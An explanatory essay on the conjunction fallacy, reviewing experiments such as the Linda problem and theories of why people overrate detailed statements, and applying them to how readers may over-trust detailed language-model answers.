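# Whether more detailed AI outputs are believed more than they should be

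## What detail does to the probability of a claim

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, tend to write detailed replies, with dates, names, amounts and causes. Each added detail could be false, so adding one can never make a statement more probable. Yet psychologists have known since at least the early 1980s that people often judge the more detailed version of a statement to be more likely. Language models produce detail easily, so people may believe their detailed outputs more than they should.

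Suppose someone asks a language model whether bus fares in their city will go up next year. The model might write:

> The city will raise its bus fares next year.

Or it might write:

> The transit authority will report a budget shortfall in the spring. Its board will vote on a fare increase in June, the increase will pass, the adult fare will go up by 25 cents, and the new fare will take effect in September.

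The one-line forecast is more likely to come true, even though the longer one reads like the work of someone who has followed the city's finances. A reader can tell which is more likely without knowing anything about buses or budgets.

### The conjunction rule

Write A for "fares go up next year" and B for some further detail, say that the rise is 25 cents. The probability that both hold is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A),

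where P(B given A) is the probability of B on the supposition that A is true. No probability is greater than 1, so the multiplication can only shrink P(A) or leave it alone. It leaves a possible A alone only when B is certain to hold if A does. This is the conjunction rule: "A and B" cannot be more probable than A by itself. Judging it more probable anyway is the conjunction fallacy.

The rule can also be proved without multiplication. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) treat an event as a set of possibilities. Throwing a 10 with two dice, for example, is a set of three possible throws. Similarly, the set of possible futures in which fares rise next year includes every future in which they rise by 25 cents. The probability of a set is the sum of the probabilities of its members, and none of these is negative, so the larger set cannot have a lower probability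 than the smaller one. The difference between the two is the probability that fares rise by some other amount.

The proof holds whether or not A and B are independent, and it doesn't require anyone to know the actual probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman describe a bet that illustrates the second point. Someone rolls a die with four green faces and two red ones twenty times, and a player bets that either red-green-red-red-red or green-red-green-red-red-red will turn up somewhere in the results. The longer sequence is the shorter one with a green in front, so the shorter one turns up whenever the longer one does. A bet on the shorter sequence therefore wins whenever a bet on the longer one would, and it can also win when the longer one loses.

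A single detail may cost very little. The trouble is that the costs multiply. Say that each of the five steps in the longer bus forecast is 90% likely, given that the steps before it have happened:

| Step | Chance, given the steps before | Chance that everything so far holds |
|---|---|---|
| Shortfall reported in spring | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Board votes in June | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Increase passes | 0.90 | 0.73 |
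| Rise is 25 cents | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| New fare starts in September | 0.90 | 0.59 |

Each step looks likely on its own, but the forecast as a whole is only 59% likely. With ten such steps, it would be 35% likely. The one-line forecast that fares will rise must be at least 59% likely, and it is probably much more likely than that, because fares could also rise without a shortfall, after a vote in October, or by 10 cents.

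The probability of each step is judged given the steps before it. In a story whose parts fit together, each step makes the next more likely, so each addition lowers the story's probability less than it would in a story of unrelated parts. But an added detail cannot raise the story's probability, however well it fits.

*Burdensome Details*, a 2007 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on reasoning and AI, suggests measuring the improbability of each claim in bits, on a logarithmic scale. A claim with a 1 in 2 chance counts as one bit, and a claim with a 1 in 16 chance counts as four. A forecast that asserts both counts as five bits, or a 1 in 32 chance, provided the 1 in 16 is the chance of the second claim given that the first is true. Yudkowsky argues that people average the bits when they should add them, so a plausible detail seems to make up for an implausible one.

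A claim can be made more detailed without adding the word "and". An exact date includes the year, and naming a city implies its country. In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025) explain this using the philosophical idea of possible worlds. A speaker who makes a claim commits to the actual world being in a certain set of possible worlds, and a more precise claim commits the speaker to a smaller set. When they used one model to make another model's answers to factual questions increasingly vague, accuracy rose.

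*When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) measures how precise a description is by counting how many entries in a large database fit it. Of about 12.4 million people in the database, 135,340 have a birthplace in England and 20,313 have one in London. On the paper's scale, from 0 for a description that fits everybody to 1 for one that fits a single person, "born in England" scores 0.28 and "born in London" 0.39. By the same counts, a blind guess that a random person in the database was born in England would be right nearly seven times as often as a blind guess of London. The London guess is more informative but also more likely to be wrong, because it rules out more people.

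Their example is Google's chatbot Bard, which in a February 2023 demonstration credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system. The first such pictures were nearly two decades older. The less detailed claim that the telescope has taken pictures of such planets would have been true. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost roughly $100 billion in market value as the mistake drew attention.

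Newer models still produce details that the evidence doesn't support, though not very often. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified*, split GPT-5.4's answers to 2,280 prompts into 11,705 separate claims, about five per answer, and found evidence for 92.3% of them. If the unsupported claims fell at random, an answer with five claims would have only about a 67% chance of being fully supported. Unsupported claims probably cluster in the harder answers, which would make the share of fully supported answers higher, but as in the bus forecast, a whole answer is still less likely to be supported than a single claim. When Huang and colleagues used software to replace doubtful claims with vaguer ones, or to drop them, the share of supported claims rose to 98.7%.

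### Detail in the claim and detail in support

So far, every detail has been part of the forecast itself. This is *detail in the claim*, something else that must be true for the claim to be true. But a model might also write, "The city will raise its bus fares next year. Ridership has fallen by a fifth since 2019, and the authority's reserves run out in March." Fares could still go up even if the ridership figure is wrong, so the figure is *detail in support*, a reason, fact or source offered for a conclusion. The conjunction rule does not limit how much this kind of detail may raise belief in the conclusion.

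A detail is part of a claim, rather than a reason given for it, if the claim would be false were the detail false. Causes are easy to mistake for reasons. In "Fares will go up because of a budget shortfall," the shortfall is part of the claim, because the forecast is wrong if fares go up for some other reason.

How much should support move a reader? Suppose a conclusion stands at 0.4 before anyone offers facts for it, and would stand at 0.8 if the facts were true. Assume also that false facts would leave it at 0.4. If *r* is the chance that the facts are true, then

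belief = *r* × 0.8 + (1 − *r*) × 0.4.

If the facts have a 90% chance of being true, belief in the conclusion should be 0.76. If they have a 50% chance, it should be 0.60. A reader who assumes 90% when 50% is right will therefore believe the conclusion too strongly by 0.16, and this excess is *undeserved credence*. The rest of the rise, from 0.4 to 0.60, is justified, since uncertain facts can still support a conclusion and a reader who ignored them would also be making a mistake. Facts that are true but irrelevant should leave belief at 0.4, however many there are.

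Real outputs usually mix the two kinds of detail, and evidence for one part of a story can seem to support all of it. Yudkowsky's example is a theory that universes replicate through black holes made by advanced civilizations. Someone who argues well for replication has not argued for the black holes or the civilizations. In the bus forecast, a leaked budget would be good evidence for the spring shortfall and some evidence for a vote on fares, but it might give no reason to expect 25 cents rather than 50.

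### How an experiment can detect undeserved credence

*Credence* is how strongly a person believes a claim, expressed as a probability from 0 to 1. A single outcome rarely shows that a credence was wrong, since an event with a 76% chance of happening still fails to happen about a quarter of the time, so researchers collect many judgments and look at two properties of the set.

*Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches how often one is right. If a well-calibrated reader gives each of a hundred answers a 0.7 chance of being correct, about seventy will be correct. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to estimate the chance that a model's answer was correct. To measure calibration, they sorted the estimates into bands and calculated the size of the gap in each band between the average confidence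 and the share of answers that were correct. They then averaged the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more judgments. A result of zero means perfect calibration. The measure ignores the direction of the gaps, so only the individual bands show whether people were overconfident or underconfident.

*Discrimination* is the ability to give higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. The score is how often a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

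A reader can have good calibration without good discrimination, or the reverse. If 60 of 100 answers are right, a reader who gives every answer a probability of 0.6 is perfectly calibrated but has no idea which answers to trust. Another reader, who gives 0.9 to each right answer and 0.8 to each wrong one, discriminates perfectly but is badly overconfident, with an average of 0.86 on answers that are right 60% of the time.

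Now for undeserved credence, which is a rise in belief that the evidence does not justify. For detail in the claim, an experimenter does not need to know the truth. If a person gives "A and B" a higher probability than A, at least one of the two numbers is wrong, whatever happens later. (When separate groups of people judge the two versions, the comparison is less clean, because the longer version may tell its readers something that the other group did not think of.)

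The effect of supporting detail is harder to test, because such detail can justifiably raise belief in a claim. The experimenter needs answers whose truth is known, and must randomly show readers either the bare answer or the same answer with an explanation. Suppose again that 60% of the answers are right, and that average credence is 0.62 for the bare answers and 0.75 for the explained ones. Because the answers are identical, the explanations have raised confidence without raising accuracy.

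Readers can become more confident after seeing an explanation without believing the answer more than they should. If 60% of the answers are correct, readers whose average confidence rises from 0.45 to 0.60 have corrected their underconfidence. An explanation might also improve discrimination by raising readers' confidence in right answers and lowering it in wrong ones. Confidence that rises above accuracy while discrimination stays the same would be evidence that readers believe detailed outputs too much. If the more detailed outputs are also more accurate, researchers have to compare the rise in confidence with the rise in accuracy.

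### Why detail costs a language model almost nothing

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model processes a very large amount of text and learns what text is likely to come next. In post-training, developers train it further to shape how it answers, for instance to follow instructions or decline some requests. The finished model produces its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

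A language model can produce a specific date as easily as a vague one. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, but only if it knew the answer. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, while the real date is in autumn. The researchers show mathematically that pretraining leads to such errors even when the training text contains none, because some facts follow no pattern that a model could learn. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has only been pretrained can be expected to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

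Post-training could teach a model to hold back when it is unsure, and to some extent it does. But Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests encourage guessing. Most of them award a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A blind guess at a birthday is right about once in 365 tries, so on average it scores slightly better than "I don't know". "Sometime in autumn" would be right about once in four, but a test that requires the exact date gives it no credit. Developers who tune their models to do well on such tests are rewarding answers like "September 30", whether or not the model has any basis for them.

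Detailed text costs very little to generate. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists a price of $40 per million output tokens for that model, one of the strongest available, so a paragraph of about 150 tokens costs developers 0.6 cents. OpenAI lists GPT-6 Sol at $10 per million, or 0.15 cents for the same paragraph. A reader would need at least several minutes to check five details in it.

### Three views of why people believe detail

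One view, which grew out of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, is that detail misleads because people judge how well a story fits or how coherent it is, and mistake that for how probable it is. Another is that trusting detail is often reasonable, because people who know a subject can usually say more about it. A third is that the question creates the effect, since people may understand "probable" or "and" differently from how the experimenter meant them, and may do much better when asked differently.

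## The view that detail wins belief it has not earned

The best-known evidence that detail misleads people concerns a fictional woman named Linda. Tversky and Kahneman described her to 142 students as 31 years old, single, outspoken and very bright. She had majored in philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They then asked which was more probable, that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the feminist bank teller, which cannot be more probable because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

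Training in statistics helped only when the comparison was easy to see. When the two statements appeared in a list with six others, 85% of doctoral students in decision science ranked the feminist bank teller above the bank teller, almost the same share as among undergraduates who had never studied statistics. When the two statements appeared alone with a rating scale, 36% of graduate students who had taken statistics courses made this error, compared with 82% of undergraduates.

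### Resemblance to a description

Tversky and Kahneman argue that people use an easier question to help them answer a hard one. Few people can work out the probability that a stranger is a bank teller, but anyone can see at once how much Linda resembles one. They call this *representativeness*, meaning how well an example fits a category, or an outcome fits whatever produced it. The conjunction rule does not apply to resemblance, so adding a detail can increase it. Linda hardly resembles a bank teller, but she resembles a feminist bank teller more closely.

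If this is right, people who rank the statements by probability should produce nearly the same order as people who rank them by resemblance. A separate group of 88 students ranked the statements by how much Linda resembles a typical member of each class, and the average ranks in the two tasks had a correlation of 0.98. When Tversky and Kahneman left out the description and told students only that Linda was a 31-year-old woman, almost all of them obeyed the conjunction rule, so the error depended on how well feminism fitted the description.

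Resemblance is often a fair guide to probability because typical things tend to be common, but it fails for narrow categories. In one group of Stanford undergraduates, 68% said that weighing 124 to 125 pounds was more representative of a female Stanford student than weighing over 135 pounds. In another group, 78% said that more of these students weighed over 135 pounds than 124 to 125. A one-pound range near the average describes the typical student well but contains few students. Similarly, a detailed forecast may describe a very typical course of events but exclude most of the possible ones.

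Experts made the error in their own field. Tversky and Kahneman asked 103 internists (specialists in adult medicine) to rank the conditions a patient might experience by probability. One patient was a 55-year-old woman with a blood clot in her lung, which typically causes shortness of breath and very rarely partial paralysis. When the list included both "partial paralysis" and "shortness of breath and partial paralysis", doctors tended to rank the pair higher than partial paralysis alone. Across five problems of this type, an average of 91% made the error.

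Of the 62 doctors the researchers asked, 60 said they had taken "partial paralysis" as one symptom among others, not as the only symptom. In a discussion with another 24 physicians, most seemed surprised and dismayed at their own answers. This reaction matters because Tversky and Kahneman reserve the word "fallacy" for errors that most people would accept as errors of reasoning once they were explained. Researchers still dispute the wording of the Linda problem, and people do better when they place bets or count cases, but the physicians' answers are harder to explain as a misunderstanding.

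### Causes and motives

In a forecast, one event is usually supposed to cause the next, whereas being a feminist doesn't lead a person to work in a bank. Tversky and Kahneman found that a causal link can also make people judge two things together more probable than one of them alone. In one problem, 58% of students thought it more probable that a randomly chosen man was over 55 and had had a heart attack than that he had had a heart attack. When the question paired one man's heart attack with the age of a second, unrelated man, 29% made the error.

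Adding a motive can have the same effect. Students read about Mr. P., a mild-mannered importer with a conviction for smuggling, whom the police were investigating. They ranked several possible findings by likelihood, including that he was a drug addict. Half the students also saw the finding that he had killed one of his employees, while the other half saw that he had killed an employee "to prevent him from talking to the police". Only 23% of the first group ranked the killing as more likely than drug addiction, compared with 50% of the second group. The killing without a stated motive is at least as likely, because it also covers other motives, such as revenge or self-defense.

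Tversky and Kahneman then turned to forecasts, asking 245 students in April 1982 about events that might happen in 1983. Each student saw only one version of each event. That July, they put similar questions to 115 participants, most of them professional analysts, at an international forecasting congress in Istanbul. The averages below are geometric means, which suit estimates that differ by large factors.

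| Outcome in 1983 | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Flood in North America that drowns more than 1,000 people (students; cause: a California earthquake) | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| United States and Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations (forecasters; accompanying event: a Soviet invasion of Poland) | 0.14% | 0.47% |

The forecasters rated the invasion and the suspension together more than three times as likely as a suspension for any reason. Many of them had used scenarios in their work.

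Tversky and Kahneman suggest that adding a cause raises the estimate because people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than to judge how likely both are. Suppose an invasion of Poland has a 1% chance, and a suspension of relations would follow it with a 40% chance. The probability of both is 0.4%. A forecaster who first thinks "if they invade Poland, relations may well break down" has something like the 40% in mind, and may not lower it enough. On this account, the forecaster understands the question but estimates too high by starting from the answer to an easier one.

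According to Tversky and Kahneman, a plan succeeds through a series of steps that may each look likely, but it can fail in many ways that each look unlikely. Success makes a better story, so people favor it even when success and failure are equally probable. They also warn that when lawyers fill gaps in a case with guesses about motive, the guesses may make the case more coherent and convincing but can only lower its probability.

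### How strongly the evidence supports a detail

In *Explaining the Conjunction Fallacy*, Tentori and Crupi (2009) report two complaints from critics of representativeness, that it is too vague to predict when people will make the error and that it fits poorly with forecasts and prognoses. They propose that people respond to how strongly the evidence supports the added detail. This support is called *confirmation*, and evidence confirms a hypothesis if the hypothesis is more probable with the evidence than without it.

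Linda cannot show whether support or probability matters, because her description supports the idea that she is a feminist and also leaves that idea very probable. To separate them, an experimenter needs a detail that is probable whatever the evidence. Tentori, Crupi and Russo (2013), in *On the determinants of the conjunction fallacy*, ran four studies of this kind. In one, participants learned that a person called O. has a degree in violin performance, and chose the most probable of three statements:

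- O. is an expert mountaineer.
- O. is an expert mountaineer and gives music lessons.
- O. is an expert mountaineer and owns an umbrella.

The correct answer is the plain mountaineer. Most participants judged that the degree supported music lessons more than it supported an umbrella. Most also judged the umbrella more probable, since almost everybody owns one.

Some invented numbers show how far support and probability can differ. Leave the mountaineering aside, and suppose that 2% of all people give music lessons but 60% of violin graduates do, while 90% of both groups own an umbrella. The degree raises the odds of music lessons from 1 to 49 up to 3 to 2, an increase of more than seventyfold. It leaves the odds of the umbrella where they were. One standard measure of confirmation is the logarithm of this factor,

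log [P(evidence given the hypothesis) / P(evidence given its negation)],

which is large for the music lessons and zero for the umbrella.

Tentori reports in a later review, *What Can the Conjunction Fallacy Tell Us About Human Reasoning?*, that music lessons attracted 83% of the wrong answers and the umbrella 17%. If people made the error because the added detail was probable, the umbrella should have attracted more of them than music lessons. The result was similar for a question about a Swiss person, where 79% of the wrong answers were "Swiss and can ski" and 21% were "Swiss and has a driving license".

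The review also suggests why people might rely on support. In ordinary life, a conclusion that the evidence strongly supports is usually probable too, so judging support instead of probability does little harm. People also seem to be better at judging support. In one study, researchers surveyed 200 students at University College London about such things as driving licenses and cigars, and used the answers to calculate the correct values. Other students there then judged how probable each trait was in a male or female student, and how much the student's sex counted for or against it. Their judgments of support were more accurate than their judgments of probability, and more stable when they repeated the task about a week later. The support judgments also predicted the direction of the students' errors about probability.

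A medical example is closer to the explanations people ask chatbots for. A patient has anemia but normal-sized red blood cells. Thalassemia trait, an inherited blood condition, typically makes the cells smaller, and alcoholism typically makes them larger, so the normal size is evidence against either one by itself. If the patient has both, the two effects could cancel out. Of 82 experienced internists, 49% ranked the combination as more probable than either condition. They were right that the combination explains the blood test better, but every patient with both conditions has each of them, so having both cannot be more probable than having either one.

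Chung, Dorst and Mandelkern (2025) challenge the confirmation account in *The conjunction fallacy*, pointing out that music lessons are also more relevant than an umbrella to a conversation about a violinist. In two experiments, they made the added detail relevant without changing its probability or the support for it, and the error became more common. Busemeyer, Wang and colleagues (2015) defend a rival theory in *The conjunction fallacy, confirmation, and quantum theory*. They show that their model, which borrows its mathematics from quantum physics, can reproduce the preference for music lessons, though they concede that it needs more assumptions to do so.

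*An evaluation of the role of inductive confirmation* (Fisk, Marshall and colleagues, 2023) reports a less favorable result. Eighty people judged the probabilities in five scenarios and how strongly the evidence supported each added detail. In the three scenarios with a description, which included Linda and the violinist, people who saw stronger support for the detail were not significantly more likely to make the error. The two without a description showed some sign of the predicted pattern. The study's violinist question did not include the umbrella, so these results don't contradict the preference for music lessons over the umbrella. It is still uncertain whether support, relevance or something else explains that preference.

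This dispute matters less than it might seem to for readers of AI outputs, because on either account the details most likely to mislead are those that fit the subject and the evidence. A language model has learned which text is likely to come next, so it will mostly produce such details. For example, a forecast about bus fares would more likely mention a budget shortfall than the color of the buses.

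The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. In the study by Fisk and colleagues, 33% to 44% of participants made the error in each scenario (36% for Linda), far below the 1983 figures. Tversky and Kahneman acknowledged that they had designed their problems to produce errors, so their percentages don't measure how common the error is in everyday judgment. They suspected that the underlying tendency to overrate whatever is representative or comes easily to mind is more common than outright violations of the rule.

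### Stories about the future

In *Burdensome Details*, Yudkowsky applies these findings to futurists. He reasons that if detail makes a story more plausible but less probable, futurists may write long, convincing histories of the future, and their audiences may accept many unsupported claims because of a few strong ones at the center. Detailed AI scenarios such as *AI 2027* raise the same concern.

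He blames this on averaging, and gives the example of a 1981 experiment about President Reagan. In it, 68% of participants thought Reagan was more likely to both support unwed mothers and cut support to local governments than to support unwed mothers. Of the two policies, only the cuts sounded like something Reagan would do.

But averaging cannot be the whole explanation. An average always lies between the numbers that go into it, so a person who averages should never rate "A and B" above both A and B. Tversky and Kahneman found that many people do. They told students about a runner whose best mile that season was 4:06, and 48% thought he was more likely to run the second half-mile in under 1:55 and finish in under four minutes than to do either. The internists who ranked thalassemia trait with alcoholism above each condition alone did the same. Averaging also predicts that an umbrella should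 be more tempting than music lessons. These results don't undermine Yudkowsky's main point, that a fitting detail can make an improbable story attractive, but they suggest that how well the parts of a story fit together matters as well as how plausible each part is.

The forecasters in Istanbul could not have compared the two versions, because each of them saw only one. Yudkowsky thinks the word "and" should have alarmed them, and that they should have cut their estimate of the chance of both the invasion and the suspension by a factor of at least four. More generally, he advises readers to ask of each detail in a story, "How do we know this detail?" If someone predicts a war fought with nanotechnology after China refuses to abide by an arms control agreement, he would ask why it should be China.

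The factor of four is harder to defend as a general rule than the question is. It comes from one comparison, in which the detailed estimate was 3.4 times the bare one. In the flood problem the ratio was only 1.4. Cutting the detailed estimate also assumes that it was too high, when the bare one may have been too low. A reader commenting on *Conjunction Fallacy*, Yudkowsky's companion essay, pointed out that a forecaster who knows the two estimates conflict still doesn't know which to change, or by how much.

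### The objection that detail is a reminder

Perhaps the forecasters who read about Poland had learned something. A forecaster asked only about a suspension of relations has to think of ways it could happen, and may overlook an invasion of Poland. Suppose she would have given the suspension a 0.14% chance, but reading about Poland makes her realize that an invasion followed by a suspension has a 0.47% chance. If she then raises her estimate for the suspension to 0.47% or more, her estimates are consistent, and the mistake is the 0.14% she would have given without reading about Poland.

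Much in the 1983 results supports this objection. Tversky and Kahneman describe the California earthquake as a "reminder" of how a flood could happen. They report that a motive raises the judged probability of an act under certain conditions, one of which is that readers would not immediately have thought of the motive. They also report probability estimates of 0.22% for a 30% fall in American oil consumption and 0.36% for the same fall alongside a dramatic rise in oil prices. This gap is smaller than the one for Poland, and they suggest the reason is that anyone who imagines such a fall in consumption will think of high prices without help. If reminders produce the effect, it should be smallest where people need no reminding. Even one of Yudkowsky's suggestions supports the objection. He says it might have helped the forecasters to think of reasons why relations could be suspended, which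 would have raised the bare estimate instead of lowering the detailed one.

The two groups' average estimates still cannot both be right, because the groups were similar and the question about a suspension covered every possible route to it, including Poland. The reminder explains the conflict by placing the error in the bare estimate, but it does not show that 0.47% was correct. Neither the invasion nor the suspension took place in 1983, but both groups had thought that by far the most likely outcome, so the events of that year cannot settle the matter either.

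The objection is much weaker against experiments in which each person sees both versions. Anyone who reads "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" alongside "bank teller" can use the reminder in judging both. If reminders were responsible for the error, it should shrink or vanish in these experiments, but among the physicians it did neither. When both the pair of symptoms and the unlikely symptom alone were on the list, the physicians gave them average ranks of 2.7 and 4.6, where 1 is most probable. When each list had only one of them, the average ranks were 2.8 and 4.3.

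Tversky and Kahneman tested a sports forecast by showing people both versions side by side, which they had not done with the Poland and flood questions. In October 1980, after Björn Borg had won his fifth Wimbledon title, they asked 93 people to rank possible results should he reach the 1981 final. Of these, 72% ranked losing the first set but winning the match as more likely than losing the first set. The added win made the forecast fit a champion better, but it did not alert people to a possibility they had overlooked, since they already knew Borg might win.

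A detailed scenario can therefore inform and mislead the same reader. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but object to using them as the main way of judging probability. To find out whether an AI-written scenario has informed or misled its readers, a researcher could ask them how likely the scenario is and how likely its outcome is on its own. Readers who had only needed a reminder would rate the outcome at least as likely as the scenario.

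## The view that trusting detail is often reasonable

People may have good reasons to trust detail. A forecast that bus fares will rise by 25 cents is more useful than a forecast that they will rise, and someone who can name the amount has often read the budget. Under the conjunction rule, a 25-cent rise still can't be more likely than a rise of any size. But some apparent mistakes about probability may be sensible preferences for informative answers or judgments about who knows the subject.

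### The value of an informative answer

Someone who only wanted to avoid being wrong could say that a plumber will charge "between $1 and $1 million". In *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Yaniv and Foster describe a trade-off in which vaguer estimates are more likely to be accurate but tell the listener less. They examined it in three studies in which participants ranked estimates in order of preference. In a later paper, Yaniv and Foster (1997) argue that researchers should treat an estimate as communication between the person who gives it and the person who uses it. On this view, a speaker may reasonably give a narrower range than they would if they cared only about being right, because a very wide one would not help the listener decide anything.

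The philosophers Dorst and Mandelkern (2021), in *Good Guesses*, turn the trade-off into a formula. Their example is Latif, who has to choose between four law schools. Of past applicants with the same choice, 38% went to Yale, 30% to Harvard, 20% to Stanford and 12% to NYU. "Yale" is a natural guess, even though Latif will probably go somewhere else. "Not Yale" is 62% likely to be true, but it would be a strange guess. Dorst and Mandelkern propose that people choose guesses with a high value of

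P(guess) × J^Q,

where Q is the share of possible answers that the guess rules out, and J measures how much the guesser cares about being informative. "Yale" rules out three of the four schools, so its Q is 3/4, while "Yale or Harvard" has a Q of 1/2. If J is 1, only probability counts, and the best guess is that Latif will go to one of the four. As J rises, the best guess becomes narrower. "Yale or Harvard" is best when J is between 2.80 and 10.25, and "Yale" is best above that.

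The same formula can favor the feminist bank teller. Linda may or may not be a feminist and may or may not be a bank teller, which makes four possibilities. "Bank teller" rules out two of them, and "feminist bank teller" rules out three. Suppose Linda has a 10% chance of being a bank teller and, whatever her job, an 80% chance of being a feminist.

| Guess | Probability | Value if J = 2 | Value if J = 5 |
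|---|---|---|---|
| Bank teller | 0.10 | 0.141 | 0.224 |
| Feminist bank teller | 0.08 | 0.135 | 0.267 |

The order changes when J passes 2.44. This is a modest value, since "Yale" is the best guess about Latif only when J is above 10.25. Dorst and Mandelkern say only that "feminist bank teller" is a better guess about Linda than "bank teller", and that people who make the error are ranking the statements as guesses. They do not say that "feminist bank teller" is a good guess, since "feminist but not a bank teller" is just as informative and nine times as probable.

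If Dorst and Mandelkern are right, people should make the error more often when the added detail is more probable given the rest of the statement. They cite an experiment about a man named Mark who holds some of the 100 tickets in a lottery. The more tickets he held, the more often people ranked "Mark is a scientist and will win the lottery" above "Mark is a scientist". But more tickets are also stronger evidence that Mark will win, so the result fits the confirmation account equally well. A better example for their theory is a study in which 56% of people made the error with a tax increase in Michigan and an Academy Award for the actress Bo Derek, because a tax increase isn't evidence for an Academy Award and doesn't resemble one.

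The violinist experiment is harder for them to explain, because the umbrella was the more probable detail but few of the errors involved it. They reply that a detail is informative only if it helps answer a question someone might sensibly ask. An umbrella may add nothing to an answer about a violinist, just as "has at least seven eyelashes" would add nothing to an answer about Linda.

Quillien (2025) reports a more direct test in *Experimenting With Guesses*. He and two colleagues showed people a box of twelve colored balls and asked them to guess the color of a ball drawn at random, naming as many colors as they liked. When nine of the balls had the same color, most people named only that color. When all four colors were equally common, almost everyone named all four. The trade-off theory predicted most of the results well but failed for a box with five balls of one color, three each of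 two others and one of a fourth. It predicted that most people would name two colors, but most named one or three. To name two, they would have had to include one of the colors with three balls and leave out the other.

These experiments asked for guesses, but Tversky and Kahneman asked for probabilities. In 1983 they considered an explanation like this one, but thought people were unlikely to read a request to rank statements by probability as one to rank them by informational value. Dorst and Mandelkern answer that people trade accuracy against informativeness whenever they think or talk, and that "What's most likely?" is a common way of asking for a guess. They repeat a story in which Kahneman told his students that they had violated a fundamental rule of logic, and one of them shouted, "So what! You just asked for my opinion!"

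The theory may explain the student's answer, but it doesn't make the answer correct as a probability. Dorst and Mandelkern accept that people are bad at conscious reasoning about probability, and that some people even bet on the longer statement. A bet pays only if the statement is true, so being informative doesn't make a statement a better bet.

A reader can therefore prefer a detailed AI forecast without believing it. A commuter may reasonably prefer the five-step bus forecast because she can use it to decide when to buy a pass. She makes a mistake only if she plans as though the whole forecast were almost certain, when it is 59% likely.

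### Detail as evidence about the source

Listeners also have a reason to take precision as a sign of knowledge. Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer (2002) found that people answering from memory adjust how precise they are, balancing accuracy against informativeness. If people become vaguer as they become less sure, a precise answer suggests that the speaker knows something.

Detail is an unreliable sign of confidence when people know very little. They may then have no answer that is both informative enough and likely enough to be correct. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) found that in this situation people often gave an informative answer despite having too little confidence in it, even though they were free to be as vague as they liked.

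How much a listener should infer from detail depends on how much more often informed people give it than uninformed people do. Suppose 100 strangers at a bus stop all predict a fare increase. Half of them are informed, and 80% of the informed strangers name an exact amount, compared with 20% of the uninformed ones. So 40 informed strangers and 10 uninformed ones name an amount, and a stranger who names one has an 80% chance of being informed. The *likelihood ratio* is 80% divided by 20%, or 4. If 95% of both groups named an amount, the ratio would be 1, and the chance that a stranger who named one was informed would stay at 50%, however exact the forecast.

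A listener who thinks a stranger is more likely to be informed should also put more trust in her main prediction. Say that informed strangers are right about a fare increase 90% of the time and uninformed ones 50% of the time. Before hearing an amount, the listener should believe in the increase with a credence of 0.70. After hearing one, the credence should be

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82.

Although "25 cents" is a detail in the claim, hearing it has given the listener a good reason to believe in the increase.

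It has not made "an increase of 25 cents" more probable than "an increase". Suppose that informed strangers who are right about the increase are also right about the amount 80% of the time, and uninformed ones 25% of the time. The listener's credence in a 25-cent increase should then be

0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.60.

This is well below 0.82, and by the conjunction rule no other choice of numbers could put it above the credence in an increase.

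The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann argued in 2003 that the conjunction fallacy is sometimes not a fallacy, because people take the reliability of sources into account. Jarvstad and Hahn (2009) describe Bovens and Hartmann's model in *Unreliable Sources and the Conjunction Fallacy*. In the model, a reliable source reports only what is true, while an unreliable source makes any given report half the time, whether or not it is true. The listener initially gives the source a 50% chance of being reliable.

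Take an unlikely claim with a probability of 0.2 and a likely one with a probability of 0.9, and assume that they are independent. A reliable source would report the unlikely claim 20% of the time and an unreliable one 50% of the time. After hearing it, the listener should lower the chance that the source is reliable from 50% to 29%. Now imagine another source that reports both claims. A reliable source would do this 18% of the time and an unreliable one 25% of the time, so the chance that this source is reliable falls only to 42%. The likely claim has made its source more credible. The listener's credences should be as follows:

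| Claim | After a source reports only the unlikely claim | After another source reports both claims |
|---|---|---|
| The unlikely claim | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Both claims | 0.39 | 0.52 |

The listener may therefore believe both claims from one source (0.52) more than the unlikely claim from the other (0.43). But these two numbers rest on different evidence, and within each column the unlikely claim alone is still more probable than both claims together. Hartmann and Meijs (2010) argue in *Walter the Banker* that it can be rational to give a conjunction a higher probability than one of its parts. In their example, as in any other of this kind, that ranking can be rational only if the listener has different evidence for the two statements.

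The model probably doesn't describe what people do with the Linda problem. The experimenters put both statements about her on the same page and asked which was more probable, without asserting either. The model would apply only if readers treated the options as reports from separate sources.

Jarvstad and Hahn worded their own test to suit the model better. They described a dull, unimaginative man named Bill to 60 students at Cardiff University and asked how much they would believe each of several statements if they heard it. If the model is right, adding another likely statement to the combination should make the source more credible and the error more common, while adding an unlikely one should do the opposite. Twelve of 20 students made the error with the original combination, 12 of 20 with an extra likely statement, and 9 of 20 with an extra unlikely one, but the differences were not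 significant. The test was weak, though, because the groups were small and the students did not find the extra "likely" statement clearly likely.

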